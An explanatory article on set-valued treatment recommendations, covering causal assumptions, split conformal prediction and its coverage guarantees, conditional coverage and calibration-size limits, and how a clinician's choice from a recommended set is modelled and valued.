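# Set-Valued Treatment Recommendations: Conformal Methods and the Clinician's Final Choice

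## Treatment rules, unseen outcomes and conformal prediction

A set-valued treatment recommendation is a list of candidate treatments for one patient, computed from the records of earlier patients. A clinician makes the final choice from the list. Most work in precision medicine instead seeks a rule that names a single treatment for each patient. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to build the lists so that they contain a best treatment with a probability fixed beforehand, such as 90%. The paper's first and revised versions differ in their claims and simulations.

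The proposal draws on causal inference and conformal prediction. Causal inference is the study of what would have happened to people under treatments they did not get. Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible answers with a known error rate.

### Policies and their value

The data include three variables for each past patient: X, the characteristics on record before treatment, such as age and test results; A, the treatment the patient got, one of K options; and Y, the outcome, on a scale where larger is better. Statisticians also define potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have had under treatment a. With four treatments, a patient has four potential outcomes, but the record contains only the one for the treatment the patient got.

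The conditional mean outcome, μ(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a], is the average outcome among patients with characteristics x who got treatment a. An optimal treatment for x is one with the highest μ(x, a), and there can be several. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps a patient's recorded characteristics to one treatment; medical papers often call it an individualized treatment rule. Its value is

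V(π) = E[μ(X, π(X))],

the average outcome if every patient gets what the policy recommends.

In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are under 60, and they recover 60% of the time on drug 1, 60% on drug 2 and 40% on drug 3. For the older half, the rates are 30%, 20% and 50%. Giving everybody drug 1 has a value of 45%. Giving the older patients drug 3 and the younger ones either drug 1 or drug 2 has a value of 55%, the highest possible.

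*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Individualized Treatment Rule*, a study of first-episode schizophrenia, applied the same measure to real prescribing. It used 9,676 held-out patients to compare a learned policy with doctors' actual choices, random choice among 15 medications, and 15 policies that each give every patient the same drug.

### What the records must satisfy

There is a gap in the definition of value. μ(x, a) describes the patients who happened to get treatment a, while a policy's value is supposed to describe what would happen if other patients got it too. Three assumptions close the gap: consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Together they license this chain:

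E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a] = E[Y | X = x, A = a] = μ(x, a).

The first equality relies on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment they got is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The second relies on consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of a patient who got treatment a is that patient's Y(a). Overlap means that patients of every kind have some chance of getting every treatment, so there are patients to average over.

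Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary hospital, as in the following hypothetical cases. Consistency fails if "physiotherapy" in the records means daily sessions at one hospital and a leaflet at another, because there is then no single Y(physiotherapy). The broad form of consistency, which also rules out interference between patients, fails if one patient's preventive antibiotic protects the patient in the next bed. Overlap fails if doctors never give a kidney-toxic drug to patients with kidney failure. Any estimate of how those patients would do on the drug is then an extrapolation from healthier people. There is unmeasured confounding if surgeons avoid operating on patients who look frail but nobody records frailty. The patients who have surgery then do better partly because they were stronger to begin with, and an algorithm trained on the records will recommend surgery too often.

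Confounding is the hardest of these to rule out, because detecting it would require data that nobody collected. Randomised trials remove the problem by assigning treatment by chance. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) and a teaching handout from UC Davis call the absence of confounding "exchangeability", but in conformal prediction the word refers to a different condition, explained below.

### The missing label

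Even if all three assumptions hold, nobody can look up which treatment was best for a past patient, because the record contains the patient's outcome on only one treatment. A patient who did well might have done as well or better on another. Even knowing that patient's outcome under every treatment would not be enough, because an optimal treatment is one with the highest average outcome among similar patients, and an individual can recover by luck on an inferior drug.

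Choosing a treatment closely resembles classification, the standard machine-learning task of assigning a case to one of several categories. A program that learns to recognise melanoma trains on images whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. For a treatment rule, the corresponding label is which of two treatments would do more for the patient, and *Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology* points out that this label is not available in practice. An algorithm has to infer it from an estimate of μ or of the value of candidate policies.

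### Why one recommendation can be arbitrary

Estimates are noisy, so when two treatments work equally well, the noise determines which one an algorithm recommends. In the invented clinic, one algorithm might estimate the younger patients' recovery rates at 61% on drug 1 and 59% on drug 2, and so recommend drug 1. Another, trained on the same records, might estimate 58% and 62% and recommend drug 2. Neither recommendation is wrong, but a clinician who sees only the name of a drug can't tell that the choice was nearly arbitrary.

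How much this happens with real patients is an empirical matter. Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023), in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, applied 22 methods to two large randomised trials. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients, and the comparison concerned aspirin against no aspirin, with survival free of dependency at six months as the good outcome. CRASH-3 tested tranexamic acid against placebo in 9,072 patients with traumatic brain injury; there the good outcome was not dying of the head injury. The researchers trained each method on two thirds of the data and evaluated its rule on the rest. A selection of their results:

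| Rule | Stroke: share treated | Stroke: value | CRASH-3: share treated | CRASH-3: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Treat everybody | 1 | 0.396 | 1 | 0.819 |
| Contrast weighted learning | 0.114 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.802 |
| Outcome weighted learning | 0.898 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.819 |
| T-learner | 0.567 | 0.388 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| A-learning | 0.501 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.859 |

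Contrast weighted learning and outcome weighted learning both treat the search for a policy as a weighted classification problem. In the stroke trial, one recommended aspirin to 11% of patients and the other to 90%, so they must have given opposite advice for at least 78%. The estimated values of the two policies differ by 0.001, with standard errors of about 0.009. In CRASH-3, the two methods disagreed about every patient. Agreement was good only within families of related methods.

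The most likely explanation is that, for most of these patients, the treatment options had nearly equal expected outcomes. In the stroke trial, Bouvier and colleagues found that letting aspirin's effect vary with patient characteristics accounted for only 0.7% of the predictive information, and that the variation was not statistically significant. They also mention overfitting and too little data as possible causes.

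A-learning is a partial exception. It estimates only the part of the outcome that depends on the interaction between treatment and patient characteristics. Its rules, and those of the closely related modified covariate method, did clearly better than the rest in both trials. In CRASH-3, A-learning gained four percentage points over treating everybody, mostly by recommending the drug to patients with moderate coma scores and reactive pupils. This is hard to reconcile with the tests, which found no significant variation in CRASH-3 either. If the gain is real, some of the disagreement between methods was error rather than indifference, and a clinician who regarded all 22 rules as equally good would have lost some of that benefit.

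Both comparisons involved only two options, and both trials assigned treatment at random. Methods also disagree on observational data. *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data* (2019) reports a study of Crohn's disease in which 145, 161 or 225 patients were recommended "top-down" therapy, depending on the method. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues give such conflicts as a main reason for recommending sets of treatments.

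### Conformal prediction with known labels

Conformal prediction is a way to decide how large a set has to be. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025). The paper illustrates the method with a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier returns "B". A probabilistic one returns "B, with probability 75%", which helps only if the 75% is trustworthy. A conformal predictor returns the set {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, and the doctor can order tests to tell which of the two the patient has.

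The most common variant is split conformal prediction. The user picks an error rate α, the highest acceptable probability that the set misses the true label, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide the labelled cases into a training part and a calibration part. Train a model on the first part and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits a case with characteristics x poorly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
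2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using its true label.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Take 19 calibration patients with confirmed diagnoses and α = 0.1. Suppose their scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.54, 0.63, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.93. The position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is 0.78. A disease stays in the set if its score is at most 0.78, which is to say if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.22. Three new patients might then fare like this:

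| Model's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Scores | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | {A} |
| 0.10, 0.55, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.95, 0.70 | {B, D} |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.75, 0.76 | {A, B, C, D} |

The "n + 1" in step 3 is a small correction that keeps coverage from falling below 90%. With 20 calibration patients, the uncorrected 90% quantile would be the 18th score, and sets built with it would contain the true label only 18 times in 21, about 86%. The correction moves the threshold to the 19th score. Eight patients are too few to support a 90% guarantee. The threshold would have to be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and every label stays in the set.

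### Why the guarantee holds, and when

To prove this for the example, we can rank the new patient's score, computed with the true diagnosis, among the 19 calibration scores from smallest to largest, assuming no ties. If the new patient is the same sort of patient as the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The set contains the true diagnosis unless the new score exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens only when it ranks 19th or 20th. The probability of a miss is therefore 2 in 20, and the set contains the true diagnosis with probability exactly 0.9.

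"The same sort of patient" here means that the patients are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite list of patients. For the argument to hold, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable with one another. The training cases don't have to meet this condition and may come from a different distribution, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

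The proof also doesn't require a correct model. The model enters only through the score, and any fixed scoring rule, sensible or not, treats the calibration patients and the new patient alike. The calibration patients must therefore be ones the model wasn't trained on. A model tends to fit its training patients unusually well, so their scores would set the threshold too low. A bad model leads to large or useless sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are pure noise, the procedure returns a random selection of labels just large enough to contain the true one at the guaranteed rate.

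With n calibration cases and no tied scores, the probability of coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 500 cases and α = 0.1, it is between 90% and about 90.2%. These figures are averages over new patients and possible calibration samples, so they do not give the probability of coverage for a particular patient's set. With a sample as small as nineteen patients, chance can make the threshold far too high or too low.

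Exchangeability is a weak assumption by statistical standards, but hospital data can easily violate it. Bellotti and Zhao describe two ways this happens. The development data may come from a different population than the one the model will serve, or the population may drift over time. If a new referral policy has brought in sicker people, a threshold computed from last year's patients has no coverage guarantee for this year's. Clinical work still relies on the assumption. For example, *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), on radiotherapy planning, bases its coverage guarantee on exchangeability between calibration and future cases.

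For treatment recommendations, a problem arises earlier, at step 2. Scoring a calibration patient requires the true label, which here is an optimal treatment, and no record contains it. Using the treatment each patient received would produce sets that validly predict what doctors prescribe rather than which treatment is optimal. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace the missing label with an algorithm's guess at the optimal treatment. The ranking argument still works, but it only guarantees coverage of the guess.

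## What a set of treatments says and what it promises

A set-valued policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded characteristics to a set of candidate treatments. An ordinary policy is the special case in which every set has exactly one member. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues read the size of the set as a sign of how uncertain the recommendation is. With three drugs available, a clinician could see four kinds of output:

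- One drug, such as {3}. The algorithm has ruled out the other two.
- Two drugs, such as {1, 2}. The algorithm has ruled out drug 3, and the clinician chooses between drugs 1 and 2.
- All three drugs. The algorithm has ruled out nothing.
- No drug. This happens when the threshold is so strict that every drug fails it. It doesn't mean that the patient should go untreated. In the revised version of their paper, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat an empty set as equivalent to the full list.

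The size of a set is only a rough guide to how certain the evidence is. A long list can come from drugs that work about equally well or from records too thin to separate them, and the clinician can't tell which from the list alone. The clinician can safely decide on cost or side effects if the drugs are equally good, but if the records are thin, one drug may be much better than the others. A list with only one drug can also be wrong, even though it looks certain.

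### How sets differ from deferral

Set-valued policies grew out of learning to defer, a framework in which an algorithm either makes the decision or hands the case to a human. A deferral rule is a set-valued policy that always recommends either a single treatment or the full list.

With two treatments, restricting a policy to recommending one treatment or deferring makes no difference. The possible sets are {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and the empty set, and a deferral rule can produce all four if the empty set, like {1, 2}, counts as deferral. With three treatments, a set-valued policy can recommend {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}, which a deferral rule cannot. With six treatments, a deferral rule has seven possible outputs, while a set-valued policy has 63 even without the empty set.

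In the invented clinic from the previous section, drugs 1 and 2 work equally well for patients under 60, and drug 3 works less well. If an algorithm can only recommend one drug or defer, and it can't tell drugs 1 and 2 apart, it has to defer, and the clinician never learns that drug 3 is clearly worse. If it can return the set {1, 2}, the clinician still learns this.

Many deferral systems have their own advantage because they also train on the human's past decisions and so learn to hand over the cases that the human handles better. The sets of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues depend on how the treatments compare and don't account for how well the clinician chooses among them.

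### Coverage, worked on five patients

Let Π*(x) be the set of optimal treatments for a patient with characteristics x, and C(x) the recommended set. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues want their sets to satisfy

P(Π*(X) ∩ C(X) ≠ ∅) ≥ 1 − α.

The set for a new patient should contain at least one optimal treatment with probability 1 − α or more. This probability is the coverage. The revised version of the paper calls it "relaxed coverage" because stricter measures exist.

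Suppose an algorithm at the invented clinic recommends the sets below. As before, drugs 1 and 2 are both optimal for patients under 60. Only drug 3 is optimal for older patients, whose recovery rates on drugs 1, 2 and 3 are 30%, 20% and 50%. The algorithm also uses weight and blood pressure, which don't affect recovery here but shift its estimates, so patients in the same age group can get different sets.

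| Patient | Age group | Optimal drugs | Recommended set | At least one? | All? | Exact match? | Share of optimal drugs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 60 | 1, 2 | {1} | Yes | No | No | 1/2 |
| 2 | Under 60 | 1, 2 | {1, 2} | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Under 60 | 1, 2 | {1, 2, 3} | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 4 | 60 or over | 3 | {2, 3} | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 5 | 60 or over | 3 | {1} | No | No | No | 0 |

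Four of the five sets contain an optimal drug, so coverage in this small group is 80%. Strict coverage, the share of patients whose set contains every optimal drug, is 60%. The exact-match rate, the share whose set contains the optimal drugs and nothing else, is 20%. The average set size is 1.8.

Patient 1 shows why strict coverage matters. The set {1} counts as covered, but it doesn't tell the clinician that drug 2 works just as well and might be cheaper or easier to tolerate. An ordinary policy that always named one optimal drug would have perfect coverage without ever revealing a tie.

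The last column shows the measure that the first version of the paper uses in its simulations, the average share of a patient's optimal drugs that the set includes, which is 70% here. A set that includes some of a patient's optimal drugs but not all counts fully toward coverage but only partly toward this measure. Patient 1's set, for example, counts as one half. The measure can therefore be lower than coverage but never higher, so a method that scores under 90% in the first version's simulations may still have 90% coverage. The revised version reports the "at least one" and "all" measures separately.

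Nobody could fill in this table for real patients, because the values in the third column are unknown. Researchers can check coverage only in simulations, where they set the true outcome rates. At a hospital, they can measure the size of the sets but can't check whether the sets contain an optimal treatment.

### Good coverage with bad sets

A coverage figure means little without the set size. A system that recommends every drug to every patient is useless, yet it has 100% coverage and 100% strict coverage.

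A set can also contain a harmful treatment alongside the best one, as Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version. The guarantee does not limit how bad the other treatments in a set can be. Patient 4's set, {2, 3}, passes every test in the table except the exact match, yet drug 2 is the worst drug for older patients. Choosing it over drug 3 cuts the chance of recovery from 50% to 20%. Even drug 1, which the algorithm left out, would have been better than drug 2.

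It also doesn't distinguish between small and large misses. If drug 1 cured 60% of some group and drug 2 cured 59.9%, the set {2} would count as a miss, just like patient 5's set, which lowers that patient's chance of a cure by 20 percentage points.

A more basic limit is that an optimal treatment is best only on average. Half of the older patients recover on drug 3, compared with 30% on drug 1. The patients who would recover on drug 1 might all recover on drug 3 as well. Or drug 3 might fail all of them, in which case drug 1 would be the better choice for 30% of older patients, yet the set {3} would still count as a perfect answer for every older patient. We can't tell from outcome rates which is true, even in a large randomised trial, because each patient gets only one drug. (A later section covers tests for individual harm.) The optimal treatment also depends on what the hospital records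 about its patients. If it began to record a relevant gene, the optimal drug would change for some of them.

### Coverage in subgroups

The 80% in the table is marginal coverage, an average over all patients. Conditional coverage is coverage for patients with given characteristics, which in the table is 100% for patients under 60 and 50% for older patients.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage overall but 0% for patients under 25, because higher coverage among older patients makes up the difference. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, give a similar example in which 90% of cases are easy to diagnose and 10% are hard. Sets that contain the right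 diagnosis in every easy case and no hard ones still reach 90% coverage, but they fail in the cases where a clinician needs help.

The problem is more serious for treatments than for diagnoses. Two patients with identical records can have different diseases, so the same set of diagnoses may be right for one and wrong for the other. But optimal treatments depend only on the recorded characteristics, so these two patients have the same optimal treatments. A finished system also gives them the same set, which contains an optimal treatment for both or for neither. So if a finished system has 90% coverage, the other 10% of patients are of particular kinds, and their sets never contain an optimal treatment. In theorems about conditional coverage, the probabilities can fall between 0 and 1 because they are also averaged over the datasets that could have been used to build the system.

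Kaur and colleagues found that, among images a classifier got wrong, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer rose. If this carries over to treatments, the patients at greatest risk of a miss are those like patient 5, whose short list looks reassuring.

It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of patient, but no method can do this usefully without further assumptions. Suppose a new patient has a combination of age, weight and test results that no earlier patient had exactly. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the records are compatible with any of the three drugs being best for this combination. A method that guarantees 90% coverage whichever drug is best must include each drug at least 90% of the time, so its sets contain at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 drugs on average.

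Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove the general result that with K options, the average set size is at least (1 − α)K, or 3.6 out of 4 when α is 0.1. A method that ignores the patient and returns the full list with probability 90% and an empty list otherwise achieves this minimum.

Accepting a weaker guarantee helps surprisingly little. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to get it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. The sets then miss for at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients all fell within one subgroup of 10%, that subgroup would still have 95% coverage. This makes the sets much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

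There are two main ways to deal with this problem. One is to make assumptions about the data. For example, the textbook prediction interval from linear regression has exact conditional coverage if the relationship is linear and the errors are normal with constant variance. The greatest lower bound method, which Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues propose alongside their conformal one, also has a conditional guarantee, but only if its confidence intervals for each treatment's average outcome are valid.

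The other option is to define the subgroups beforehand. A hospital could calibrate separately for patients under 60 and over 60, giving each group its own threshold and guarantee. This works well for a few large groups, but every further division leaves fewer calibration patients in each. Kaur and colleagues instead vary the threshold with the classifier's confidence and with a "trust score", which compares a case's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from examples of other classes. In their tests, this generally made coverage more even, including across skin types in clinical photographs. But the trust score requires training examples with known labels, which treatment records don't supply.

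Marginal coverage limits how many patients can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of patients have conditional coverage, averaged over calibration sets, of at least 1 − α/δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of patients have coverage of 50% or more, because if more than 20% had coverage below 50%, they alone would push the overall miss rate above 10%. For the worst-served tenth of patients, the lower bound on coverage is zero.

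More data won't necessarily help that tenth. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) illustrates this by fitting straight lines to data where the true relationship isn't a straight line, such as a wave. Coverage at particular values of x can then stay far from the target however many cases there are.

### A single calibration set

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so it best fits a hospital that repeatedly recalibrates its system with new patients. Most hospitals would calibrate once and then use the system for months or years, and their one calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance.

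Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, as its advocates often point out. The central objection of Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, is that this can create a false sense of safety, because medical data are often scarce. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images to sort colon tissue into nine types. They then calibrated it many times, each time with a different small set of images and a target of 90% coverage, and measured the resulting coverage. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. Shortfalls of that size disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

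The 19% is easy to check by hand. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% exactly when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. In general, if the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores and there are no ties, the coverage that a calibration set produces follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set produces low coverage. Under this distribution, the chance of coverage below 85% is 11% with 50 calibration cases and 1.5% with 200.

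A less familiar guarantee does apply to a single calibration set, and gives the probability that the set will deliver at least a given coverage. Kladny and colleagues consider this guarantee informative only for very large calibration sets, but that depends on how large a shortfall in coverage is tolerable. By the same arithmetic, a hospital with 200 cases can be 98% sure of at least 85% coverage, but it would need roughly 2,400 to be 95% sure of at least 89%. The critique is therefore most serious for rare conditions, small clinics, and anyone who divides the calibration patients into many subgroups. Kladny and colleagues also note that their argument doesn't generally apply to some related methods, such as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) confidence sets and risk-controlling prediction sets.

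Even a large calibration set supports the coverage guarantee only for patients from the same population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. On test patients from the original data set, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%, and four of the models met the target. On a small demonstration sample from another patient database, used as a stress test, all five models had coverage between 21% and 25%, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two possible labels at random. The study attributes the drop to the change of population, not to the conformal method.

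## Modelling the human's choice and valuing a set

Patients' outcomes depend on which treatment the clinician chooses from the set, and the clinician may choose a worse one even when the set contains an optimal treatment. In the invented clinic, the set {2, 3} gives older patients a 50% or a 20% chance of recovery, depending on the choice. We therefore have to specify how the clinician chooses before we can value the set.

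### Choice functions

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe the clinician with a choice function, written δ. It takes a set of treatments and a patient's recorded characteristics and returns one treatment from the set, possibly at random. If q(x, a) is the probability that it picks treatment a for a patient with characteristics x, the set-policy value is

V(C, δ) = E[Σₐ q(X, a) μ(X, a)],

the average outcome if every patient gets what δ picks from their set. A set-valued policy combined with a choice function is an ordinary policy, perhaps with some randomness in it. Researchers can therefore estimate its value from past records under the usual three assumptions: consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

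Under this definition, the clinician must choose from the list and can't use information relevant to the outcome that isn't in the record. The second restriction is awkward because private knowledge is a common reason for keeping a human in charge. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns something from a patient's attitude that no database contains.

Such knowledge can greatly improve the choice. Suppose drug 3 would fail all of the 30% of older patients whom drug 1 would cure, and a clinician can recognise these patients from an unrecorded sign. By choosing from the set {1, 3}, this clinician would cure 80% of older patients, while no choice function can cure more than 50%. But if past doctors had also acted on the sign, the records would be confounded and the estimates of μ would be wrong. So the values are easiest to trust when past clinicians had no useful private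 information, but then there is less to gain from leaving the choice to clinicians.

### Three stand-ins for the clinician

Most clinics have no guideline that fixes the choice function in advance, so the analyst has to assume one. As an example, a hypothetical clinic prescribes one of four doses of a drug. The figures below are for one type of patient, for whom the algorithm recommends the set {low, medium, high}.

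| Dose | Expected outcome | Share of past prescriptions | Patients with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Medium | 6.8 | 0.3 | 8% |
| High | 7.0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Very high (not in the set) | 4.0 | 0.1 | 40% |

The simplest model of the clinician's choice is a uniform random pick, which gives each treatment in the set the same chance. Under this model, the set's value here is (7.0 + 6.8 + 5.0)/3, or about 6.27.

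The revised version of the paper by Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also uses a propensity rule, which picks treatments in proportion to past prescribing. The propensity e(a | x) is the share of past patients with characteristics x who got treatment a. The rule sets treatments outside the list to zero and rescales the rest:

q(x, a) = e(a | x) / g(x) for each a in C(x), where g(x) is the sum of e(a | x) over the set.

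In the example g is 0.9, so the value is (0.5 × 7.0 + 0.3 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 5.0)/0.9, or about 6.71.

A third stand-in always picks the lowest dose in the set, as a guideline on reducing doses might require. This is the rule that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues apply to fertility treatment, where high hormone doses can be dangerous. The four ways of choosing compare like this:

| Choice from {low, medium, high} | Expected outcome | Patients with side effects |
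|---|---|---|
| Best on the measured outcome | 7.0 | 20% |
| Propensity | 6.71 | 14% |
| Uniform | 6.27 | 10% |
| Lowest dose | 5.0 | 2% |

The same set can thus have a value anywhere from 5.0 to 7.0. The stand-ins also differ in how heavily they penalise a long list. If the algorithm dropped the low dose, the uniform value would rise from 6.27 to 6.9, while the propensity value would rise only from 6.71 to about 6.93, because clinicians rarely prescribed the low dose.

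The propensity value is also the average outcome of past patients whose doctors chose an option on the list, adjusted so that each kind of patient counts in its proper proportion. This interpretation doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. For the full list of four doses, the value equals the average outcome of past practice, here 6.44. Removing the very high dose raises it by about 0.27.

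### Is the uniform value a lower bound?

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues argue that the uniform value is a floor for what a competent clinician would achieve. Their reasoning is short:

1. The clinician chooses from the set.
2. For every kind of patient, the clinician's choice has an expected outcome at least as high as a random pick from the set.
3. An inequality that holds for every kind of patient also holds on average, so the set-policy value with the real clinician is at least the uniform value.

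The last step is arithmetic. The requirement to choose from the set fails wherever clinicians may override the list, which most hospitals would presumably want to allow. The remaining claim, that clinicians do better than a random pick, is stronger than the conclusion needs, since a clinician could do worse than chance for some patients and make up for it with others. It also sounds modest, because most people would expect a trained doctor to do better than chance.

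But it concerns only the measured outcome. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes offering clinicians several options because treatments with nearly equal survival can differ in other ways. A larger dose may have severe side effects, for example, or a patient may prefer the less invasive of two procedures. A clinician who uses the list to weigh such differences may knowingly accept a lower measured outcome.

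Whether that breaks the bound depends on how much benefit the clinician gives up to avoid side effects. In the example, a clinician who always gives the medium dose gets 6.8 with 8% side effects, which is better than the random pick on both measures. One who always gives the low dose gets 5.0, well below the supposed floor of 6.27. A clinician who gives the low dose to more than about 37% of these patients falls below the floor even if the rest get the high dose. The clinician may still be right that avoiding side effects is worth the loss.

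In the fertility data, always choosing the lowest dose in the set yielded slightly fewer follicles than choosing at random, but gave better control of a hormone linked to complications. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recommend this rule as clinically sensible, even though it violates the premise of their lower bound.

Including side effects in the outcome, so that Y measures everything the clinician cares about, makes the premise much more plausible. But Tang and colleagues point out that it is hard to design a single score that suits people with different goals. A hospital that had such a score would also have less reason to offer a list. Reporting a second outcome next to the first, as in the table above, is easier and lets readers weigh the two.

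A set can also be given a lower bound without assuming anything about the clinician's skill or motives. Tang and colleagues value a set by its worst treatment, which is 5.0 in the example. They took the idea from earlier work on decision support. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) distinguishes a policy that randomises with stated probabilities from one that offers several actions without stating their probabilities. The second kind allows only best-case and worst-case analysis, and the aim is to keep performance near the optimum whatever the user picks.

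Tang and colleagues build this into the set by requiring its worst-case value to be at least 1 − ζ times the best achievable value, where ζ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 5%, the cutoff in the example is 6.65, which excludes the low dose. The rule gets stricter when clinicians choose repeatedly, as they do every few hours in intensive care. If the reward comes only at the end, two choices that each lose 5% leave about 90% of the best value, so the calculation has to allow for poor choices later.

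The argument about floors hardly matters for a set like {medium, high}, whose uniform value is 6.9 and worst value is 6.8. It matters when a set mixes good and bad treatments, and the uniform value is then better read as the result of one particular way of choosing than as a floor.

### Does past prescribing predict the choice?

The propensity rule looks more realistic than a random pick because it is at least based on what clinicians have done. We can also use it to partly check the premise that clinicians beat chance. In the example they did, with a value of 6.71 against 6.27 for a random pick. If the shares for the low and high doses were swapped, the propensity value would be 5.82, which is worse than a random pick.

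But the rule relies on past shares, which can become outdated. If a new guideline warns about side effects and the shares of the low, medium and high doses change from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the value of the same set falls to 6.04, while an estimate from the old records is still 6.71. A newly approved drug has no past share. The shares are also averages over many doctors, so they may describe none of them. A clinic in which half the doctors always prescribe the high dose and half always prescribe the medium dose has the same shares as one in which every doctor alternates between the two.

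A subtler assumption is that removing options from the list doesn't change the ratios in which clinicians choose the remaining ones. If they chose the high dose over the medium dose by five to three, they would still do so without the very high dose on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a good deal of experimental evidence contradicts it.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model for people who label images. Say an expert shown a picture of a cat answers "cat" 80% of the time, "dog" 15% and "deer" 5%. If the system offers only {cat, deer}, the model predicts that the expert will answer "cat" in 80 cases out of 85, or 94%.

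They then tested what happens if the assumption fails. In the most severe version, everyone who would have said "dog" switches to "deer", so the expert is right only 80% of the time and gains nothing from the shorter list. The test used photographs of ten kinds of object, which experts alone labelled correctly 94.7% of the time. With the original model, the sets raised accuracy to between 98.7% and 99.0%, depending on the classifier. Even under the most severe violation, experts did better with the sets than alone, because the classifiers were so accurate that many sets contained only the correct label. These experts were simulated from real people's past answers, and nobody used the system. Treatment sets are unlikely to have the same protection, because a good set should often contain several options.

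In the dose example, this kind of failure does limited damage because only a tenth of past patients got the very high dose. If their doctors all moved to the low dose, the value would be 6.54, and if they all moved to the high dose, it would be 6.74. Neither is far from the propensity value of 6.71. The error could be much larger if the set excluded half of past prescriptions.

A larger risk is that the list changes what clinicians prescribe even when their usual choice is on it. Someone who used to give the high dose might settle on the medium one because it now looks like a compromise. Another might take the low dose's inclusion as an endorsement. If every clinician took the list to mean that all its treatments are equally good, a uniform pick from the list would describe their choices better than their past prescribing records would.

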